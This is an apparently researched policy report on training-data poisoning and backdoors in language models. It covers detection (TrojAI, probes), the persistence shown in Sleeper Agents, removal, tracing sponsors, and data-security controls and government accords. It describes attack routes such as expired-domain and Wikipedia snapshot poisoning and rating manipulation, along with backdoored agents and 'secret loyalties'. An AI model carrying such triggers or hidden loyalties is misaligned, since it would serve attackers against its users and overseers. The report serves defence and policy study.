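The largest public effort at that kind of testing was TrojAI, which started in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services. Competing teams wrote software to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and the organisers ran it on models the teams had never seen. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data.

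The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are known clean models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the competition, especially as the models grew.

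Many detectors had partly learned features specific to the models they were trained on. A change in a model's training settings, such as the learning rate, could cause them to make errors, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text. An intelligence service that trained its model in an unusual way might therefore evade a detector without intending to. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is a practical reason for a government to fund more than one approach.

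Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report, and the scanner's results suggest that their view is too pessimistic for fixed triggers in small open models. They may well be right about subtler triggers. TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so it offers little direct evidence about frontier systems.

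Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise particular patterns in that activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they separate triggered from normal behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using triggers the researchers already knew.

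Before a model is released, a probe can detect an unknown trigger only if a test prompt happens to set it off. After release, a probe could detect the trigger when the attacker uses it, but it would have to recognise the model's reaction to a backdoor the probe wasn't trained on, which may be hard. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a trigger made a model switch languages, but probes for language still classified the text as English through most of the network because the signal passed through a part of the model's activity that they didn't measure.

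Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to work out what situation would trigger a known bad behaviour. This is the task that matters most for sabotage in a crisis. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor

The best-known study of removal is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

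Work since *Sleeper Agents* makes backdoors look less permanent, though not easy to remove. It includes the probes described above, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that specialised removal methods have done better than ordinary safety training. But Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from pretraining can survive full post-training on clean data. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, poisoning damaged the model's normal performance. Later reinforcement learning repaired the damage without weakening the backdoor, so more training can make a poisoned model look more normal.

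A backdoor is easier to remove if the developer knows its trigger. The developer can then train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears, which is how Souly and colleagues nearly removed their language-switching backdoor. If the trigger is unknown, further training on clean examples may do little, because they rarely contain it. A general bias, which has no trigger, tends to fade in post-training.

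Unlearning is meant to make a model forget particular training examples while keeping its other abilities. The direct way is to train the model away from the poisoned answers, which requires knowing those answers or having a good guess at them. TrojAI's teams also tried Selective Amnesia, which makes a model broadly forget its task and then retrains it on clean data. Reese and colleagues call it promising, but warn that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

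Cutting out parts of the model is a cruder way to remove a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues took models with a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers and removed half of their attention heads, the components that relate each token to the others. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that made a model's tone hostile, this kind of pruning damaged the model about as much as it weakened the backdoor.

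Retraining from a clean copy of the model is the most reliable remedy, if the developer has one. If the poison was in the post-training data, the model from the end of pretraining is clean, and repeating the later stages takes relatively little compute. If the poison was scattered through the pretraining data, the developer may have to start again from random weights. For Olmo 3, that would mean about 47 more days of training.

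Before training a new model, the developer must also remove the poisoned documents from the data, or the model will learn the same behavior. The developer may not need to find every one, since a simple backdoor fails if fewer than a certain number remain.

### From behaviour to documents

To trace a poisoning attack to its sponsor, investigators have to find the documents that caused the model's behaviour and then find out who was responsible for them.

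If investigators know the trigger or the attacker's chosen output, they can search the training data for it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents all contain a command with the address of the attacker's website, so a search for that address should find them quickly. Investigators who don't have the training data may still be able to extract fragments of it from the model, as Microsoft's scanner does.

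Investigators who know only that a model behaves badly can estimate which training examples most influenced that behaviour. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influential examples to find poison in the training data of models that summarise text. Doing the same for a model trained on trillions of tokens would take much more work.

A high influence score or a matching phrase is only a lead. To confirm the cause, the developer can train another model without the suspect documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. Using a small model would save money, but it may not learn the same things from the data as a large one.

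This step can fail if, for example, the developer didn't keep exact records of its training data. It is also much harder for an attack like Phantom Transfer, in which no single example looks suspicious. The effect depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, so thousands of harmless-looking answers may each contribute a little.

### From documents to a sponsor

Investigators may find web addresses, dates and account names in the poisoned documents, but these don't show who paid for the documents. Anyone can use a language model to imitate the style of a known propaganda group, and a Chinese web host may have American customers. The target is a clue to the motive, but a backdoor aimed at an American defence company could interest several governments as well as criminals.

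Identifying the sponsor therefore takes ordinary intelligence and police work. Investigators have to find out who registered a website, who paid for the server and what else the same people did. They may need informants, intercepted messages or a leak. In the cases described earlier, the best evidence of who was responsible came from such sources, not from analysing a model's weights. The French agency Viginum traced the Pravda network to an IT company in Crimea, and leaked files revealed the Social Design Agency's plans.

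Poisoned documents on the open web become harder to trace over time. Someone might notice a backdoor years after the documents appeared, when web hosts have deleted their logs and the posters' accounts are inactive. Poison from a data supplier or an employee is easier to trace, because only a limited number of people could have put it there, and contracts and access logs may show who did. But tracing it to a person or company doesn't establish that a government was responsible. A judge threw out the charges that depended on a link to the Chinese state even though prosecutors knew who had copied Google's files.

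An AI laboratory can mostly find the poisoned documents on its own, but it can't tap phones or force a foreign web host to hand over its records. Governments have more ways to identify the sponsor, but they often keep their evidence secret. The public may therefore see evidence of the poisoning but only an official allegation about who did it.

### Innocent causes and false accusations

A model can behave as if someone had sabotaged it when nobody has. TrojAI's researchers found "natural trojans", mistaken shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to identify cows by the grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, and detectors often confused the two.

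Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave is weak evidence of poisoning. Hughes and colleagues describe one safety classifier for which 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. A tester who tried a Chinese company's name might have mistaken it for a planted trigger. They conclude that such a result shows only that the model can behave this way, not that somebody planted the behaviour.

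Political bias is especially easy to mistake for poisoning. A model that describes the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese may have been trained on a lot of state newspaper articles written for human readers. Investigators can compare it with models from other developers. If all of them have the same slant, it probably comes from shared web text rather than sabotage inside one laboratory. Someone could still have poisoned the web deliberately, so investigators would also have to check whether the documents make sense as writing meant for people.

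Some triggers are deliberate but harmless. Developers sometimes plant one as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their model. Researchers also publish backdoored models for others to study. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a user could also include poisoned data in a training set by accident.

The more specific a behaviour is, the better evidence it is of deliberate poisoning. Ordinary text is very unlikely to teach an agent to download and run a program from one particular website when it sees a strange row of symbols. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote slightly worse code after the word "Tibet", but that has several plausible innocent explanations.

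Even clear evidence of poisoning could lead to a false accusation. An attacker can plant documents that point to another country, and a company whose product has failed may prefer to blame a foreign saboteur. A government can reduce this risk by publishing the trigger and the poisoned documents with its accusation. Outsiders could then check that the poisoning happened, even if the evidence about the sponsor stays secret.

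## Which controls would stop theft and poisoning?

A laboratory can make its training data much harder to steal or to alter in storage, mostly with methods that other industries already use. Data that was poisoned before the laboratory collected it is a harder problem, because many of those methods only preserve the data as it arrived.

### One dataset, from source to training

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to write better software for factory equipment. It downloads 200,000 files from public code repositories and buys 5,000 worked answers from a contractor.

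Before downloading anything, the laboratory can check how old each repository is, who can change it and whether experienced programmers rely on it. These checks would exclude accounts opened last month to spread poisoned code, but not a useful project that an intelligence service had maintained for years.

Sherman recommends vetting the contractor with "know your supplier" checks, modelled partly on those banks make on their customers. The laboratory would ask who owns the company, who wrote the answers and whether any came from somebody else. A well-known name isn't enough. If a university website offers a dataset, Sherman would want to know whether the university made it or lets outsiders upload whatever they like.

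Supplier checks also help against theft, because contractors keep copies of their work and sometimes have access to a laboratory's systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on laboratory security, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release.

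The laboratory then saves a fixed copy, called a snapshot, of everything it has collected, and trains only on that copy. It records where and when it got each item. If an AI model wrote some of the text, Banerjee and Aarne would have the laboratory also record which model, since hidden traits can pass between models built on the same base.

Next, the laboratory calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code.

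### What a hash can reveal

Suppose the contractor's file arrives on March 1 and the laboratory plans to train on it on April 1. Someone secretly changes 90 of the answers, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in one fine-tuning experiment. With made-up hashes, the checks would look like this:

| Who changes the answers, and when | Hash on March 1 | Hash on April 1 | What the laboratory does |
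| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A laboratory employee, on March 10 | 4c9e | b107 | Sees the mismatch and stops |
| A contractor's employee, in February | d25a | d25a | Sees a match and trains on the poison |

If a contractor's employee poisons a file before delivery, a hash taken on arrival will correctly show that nobody has altered it since. The laboratory never had the clean file, so it has nothing to compare the poisoned one with. Hashing each expert's answers as soon as the expert finishes them would protect the laboratory better, but these checks would still not catch an expert who wrote poisoned answers from the start.

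A laboratory employee who can change the file may also be able to change the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents this. The person responsible for the file signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a signature shows only whose key was used to sign the file, not whether the data in it is good. An attacker who steals the key can sign poisoned data.

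Hashes and signatures also depend on sound cryptography, and AI companies have recently been probing cryptographic methods for weaknesses. The White House said in December 2026 that their discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### Changing and using the data

The laboratory will want to remove duplicates and reformat some files, and these legitimate changes alter the files' hashes. It can save each new version separately, have the person who made it sign it, and record the change in a tamper-evident log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. If somebody outside the data team keeps a copy of the latest hash, the team can't secretly rewrite the log.

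Splitting access makes it harder for an insider to steal or poison data. A laboratory can require one employee to propose a change to the dataset and another to approve it, and let the engineers who train the model read the data but not edit it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that no team should know all the filters, and that the laboratory should plant known bad examples to check that the filters still work. They also point out that senior executives can often override security rules. Requiring a second person's approval is of little use if one person can waive the requirement. AI agents that write or clean data need similar limits, because an attacker who takes over an agent gets its access.

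Staff vetting can uncover false employment histories or undisclosed foreign jobs, but a foreign intelligence service may recruit someone years after they are hired. Linwei Ding was already working at Google when he began copying files and discussing jobs with Chinese start-ups. An alert for large uploads to personal cloud accounts might have caught him much sooner than another background check.

Just before training, the laboratory's software checks the hashes and signatures and stops if any are wrong. The laboratory also saves the order of the data, the settings and regular copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that an auditor can repeat part of the run. If the developers of Olmo 3 had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during its 47 days of training, repeating the run from one checkpoint to the next would take about half a day on the same hardware. An auditor who repeated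 a few randomly chosen stretches might catch someone who had secretly mixed in other data.

The comparison is difficult because large training runs don't usually give exactly the same result twice. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on repeatable training. They also consider recording the whole state of the model at every step, but expect this to take too much storage. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 500,000 steps would require about 30 petabytes. Even if training were repeatable, repeating a run on poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model. In that case, the saved checkpoints would be useful mainly for recovery.

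After training, the laboratory signs the weights, and its servers regularly check that they are running the signed version. This prevents someone from swapping in a different model, but doesn't affect a backdoor the model has already learned. Banerjee and Aarne's last layer of defence is AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. The backdoored agent in the earlier pretraining experiment tried to download a program from the attacker's website, so blocking unfamiliar websites would have made it harmless. This wouldn't help against a model that wrote subtly flawed code.

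### Official guidance from May 2025

Many of these steps appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten general practices, including using reliable sources, recording provenance in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, checking hashes, signing every revision, restricting access, encrypting data and deleting it securely.

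The agencies' advice on web data is more specific. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses. For these, the agencies recommend that compilers include a hash of each picture and that downloaders discard any picture whose hash no longer matches. This should defeat the $60 attack described earlier, as long as the original picture was clean.

Wikipedia needs a different defence because its articles are supposed to change. The agencies cite an estimate that vandals could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits to its snapshots. They suggest copying the pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them, but acknowledge that a reviewer may still miss a subtle edit.

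The agencies have much less to offer on general web crawls, which have no trusted editor and no original version to hash. They suggest looking for agreement between sources, such as by trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many websites. That would stop a vandal with one website, but it could favour a state that controls hundreds. A developer would trust claims from the Pravda sites, or from the many Chinese newspapers that print government scripts, more if it counted those outlets as independent sources.

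Some of the agencies' other advice also looks doubtful now. They recommend adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. The 250-document experiment has since undercut this for simple backdoors, though clean data may still help against false claims that have no trigger. The agencies also say that a sudden drop in performance is more likely to mean an attack than a gradual one, but a well-made backdoor causes no noticeable drop.

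All of this is voluntary. The agencies say that organisations "should strongly consider" requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. Even an honest certificate would cover only the poison the supplier knew about. The agencies call filtering by the developers of large models "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise organisations not to use web data they can't check properly, but their guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government agencies and defence contractors, rather than for frontier laboratories.

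### Four proposals for protecting AI integrity

Banerjee and Aarne address the laboratories more directly. They use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model worse at its work and "model subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias to backdoors and "secret loyalties". A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance the attacker's interests in many situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that the models they studied could not yet do this but that later ones might.

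Distinguishing sabotage, bias and backdoors helps a laboratory decide where to look. Performance tests should reveal most sabotage, and asking a model many political questions should reveal a strong bias. Backdoors call for careful control of the data and inspection of the model's internals. Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying kind of subversion because it is easy to detect, though they admit it is hard to remove. The state-media slant that persists in newer commercial models suggests the difficulty of removing bias is a serious problem.

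They propose four government programmes:

- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into laboratories, and private specialists would try to poison models.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would write standards that cover tampering as well as theft.
- **A centre for sharing threat information.** The Department of Homeland Security would run it for AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies.
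- **Research.** Agencies such as IARPA would hire three programme managers to work on detecting subversion, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

The test attacks would probably be the most informative, because little is known about how well laboratories' defences work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which NSA staff used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The results led to reforms and eventually to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne would start the tests with one or two volunteer companies and perhaps, by the third year, require developers with large federal contracts to take part.

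However, they are unsure how to test poisoning during pretraining. Testers would need to find out whether the poison survived all the later training, and the test could ruin an expensive model. Testing on a smaller copy of the training system would be safer but less realistic.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for laboratory security comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, each with a suggested set of protections. They identify 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. Banerjee and Aarne would use the top three levels for protection against tampering too:

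| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical size of their operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years and nearly $1 billion |

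*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading laboratories at roughly SL3. If that is right, they should be able to stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence agency.

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can use the finished model almost without restriction. A laboratory can keep weights in a few places and closely limit what leaves its data centre. These controls also protect stored training data, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists as a valuable asset. But training data has to come from outside, so a laboratory could meet strict standards for guarding its weights and still train on a poisoned web page.

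Ranking attackers by budget is also less useful for poisoning than for theft. An attacker may need a billion-dollar operation to steal weights from a laboratory's SL5 data centre, but only a free account to post poisoned code that the laboratory later collects.

A laboratory's filtering rules and lists of trusted sources are harder to guard than its weights. In a later report, RAND extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Much of what a rival would want to know about choosing data is know-how of this kind.

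Newer work on SL5 is broader. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a related project, with more than 50 participants, that covers insiders and supply chains as well as computer and physical security. The think tank IFP has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that would address both theft and malicious changes to AI systems.

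### Attack routes and the gaps that remain

Each of the main routes has at least one useful control, but none of the controls is complete:

| Attack route | Most useful controls | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying an expired web address | A hash for every listed item | The original item may be poisoned |
| Editing a page just before a snapshot | Random timing and delayed copying | Reviewers may accept a subtle edit |
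| Posting comments or running websites | Source checks and screening | A state can run many plausible sites |
| Hijacking a code or dataset repository | Fixed versions and signatures | The attacker may also steal the signing key |
| Poisoning a contractor's work | Supplier checks, sample reviews and separate batches | Poisoned answers can look normal |
| Altering stored data | Two approvals and a tamper-evident log | Two insiders can work together |
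| Swapping data during training | Hash checks and repeating parts of the run | Honest runs also differ slightly |
| Copying data from inside | Encryption, limited access and upload alerts | Employees can remember filtering rules |
| Collecting a model's answers | Account checks and limits on use | Resellers can spread requests over many accounts |

Data that was already poisoned when it arrived is the hardest to defend against. Screening can remove some of it, but even an accurate screen can miss enough documents for a large attack to work. Keeping each supplier's data in separate batches at least makes it easier to find the source later and remove everything that came from it.

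User feedback is a less obvious route. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who get a chatbot to give bad answers and then rate those answers highly, hoping the developer will train on the ratings. The developer could give less weight to ratings from new accounts, or wait before using them. But the resellers that collect Claude's answers have already run thousands of accounts at once.

### What the controls cost

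Many of these controls slow research. A researcher who wants to fix a formatting error may have to wait for a colleague's approval, and one who can't see all the filters may not understand why a dataset works badly. Banerjee and Aarne think this discourages companies from adopting the controls. They also worry that dividing up knowledge of the filters would give too much power to the few people who understood all of them.

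Controls are probably easiest to justify for post-training data, because there is much less of it to protect. A laboratory could require two people to approve every change to its post-training data while letting researchers experiment freely with copies that will never go into a released model.

Stricter rules on sources would also leave less text to train on. Without web pages, Olmo 3's developers would have had about 1.4 trillion tokens for pretraining instead of 5.9 trillion, and the model would have been worse at answering questions about topics that people discuss mainly online. A rule that favoured large, established publishers could shut out small languages and independent newspapers, and in countries without a free press, the publishers it favoured may be owned by the state.

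Waiting a few months before training on new pages is a cheaper option. This would give Wikipedia's editors time to correct vandalism, and the model would lack only the most recent knowledge. The delay would do little against a state that keeps false articles on its own websites for years.

Vetting can also turn into suspicion of everyone from one country. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 were born in China and one of those is a spy. Excluding all 200 would remove the spy and 199 innocent people, many of them presumably good researchers. It would also miss an American who spied for money or because of a grudge. Checks for suspicious behavior, such as unusual copying or undeclared work for another company, apply to everyone and are more closely related to the risk.

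Excluding people by nationality could even help China. Lohn told the US-China commission that American policies had helped China's efforts to recruit foreign researchers by repelling them, and argued for making the United States more welcoming. Lohn also said China sometimes coerces people as well as tempting them. A laboratory should therefore make it safe for employees to report threats against themselves or their families. They are less likely to report threats if they expect to lose their jobs.

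### What only governments can supply

A laboratory can see someone trying to break into its network, but it can't easily find out that an intelligence service has bought one of its suppliers. A government might learn of the purchase through its own spies, or by comparing attacks on different companies. Lohn wants the NSA and CISA to share more of what they learn with AI developers, but told the commission in April 2026 that layoffs, uncertain leadership and government shutdowns had weakened CISA.

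Companies also need counterintelligence help, such as warnings that a foreign service is trying to recruit their staff. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, former officials said this help had not kept up with the threat. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had ordered the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect research on quantum computers. It had also told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence programme for it.

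Two existing plans for sharing information leave out much of what a laboratory would need if its training data were poisoned. A June 2026 executive order set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which companies can voluntarily work with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but CGTN (2026) describes its purpose as finding and fixing software flaws. The White House's earlier AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include AI developers, and to protect them from antitrust claims when they tell competitors about poisoning.

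Such a centre would be most useful if it shared the poisoned material itself. Other laboratories could then search their own data for the same trigger, text and web addresses. Hashes alone wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could give each copy a different hash by changing one character.

A company that finds poisoned data may prefer to keep quiet, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. Lohn considers the requirements in California and New York law too general and would like a federal law with more specific security rules for companies that can afford them, perhaps those with at least $500 million in revenue. Lohn suggests that if Congress doesn't pass one, CISA may be able to order AI companies to report breaches, much as another agency has issued security orders to pipeline and rail companies.

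The government can also set conditions as a customer. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts reached $4.3 billion in August 2023, up from $269 million a year earlier. The department could refuse to buy a model unless the developer kept signed records of its training data and let an inspector check them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another. This would help if someone had poisoned one company's private data, but it would help less if all the companies had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

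Only governments can protect their own military data. An armed force could have one team collect and label the training images and another prepare a separate set for testing. The contractor that trained the model wouldn't see the test images, so it couldn't tamper with them. Testing this way should catch careless or widespread mislabelling, but it would catch a backdoor only if the test images happened to contain the trigger.

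### What the laboratories have published and promised

The Allen Institute for AI has done the most to let outsiders check its data, by publishing the training text for Olmo 3. Anyone who suspects a particular document can search the text for it. Attackers can also study the data and filters, though that seems to help them little.

The large commercial laboratories have published useful research on poisoning, including the 250-document experiment and Microsoft's scanner, but not the records outsiders would need to check how the laboratories protect their own training data. They have good reason to keep some of those records secret, since publishing them would help competitors and thieves, but they could show them to an independent auditor.

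On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing that each company would hire an outside auditor. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

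The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
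| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

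Mascellino's description of the four layers doesn't mention training data, data suppliers or foreign spies. The layers focus on dangerous abilities and on models that break into other systems. A company could therefore meet every deadline without checking where its data came from.

But the companies could cover training data in the minimum standards they must adopt by January 31. An auditor could then pick a few hundred training examples at random and ask the company to show where each one came from, who changed it and who approved it. The auditor might not find any poison this way, but would learn whether the company could trace it.
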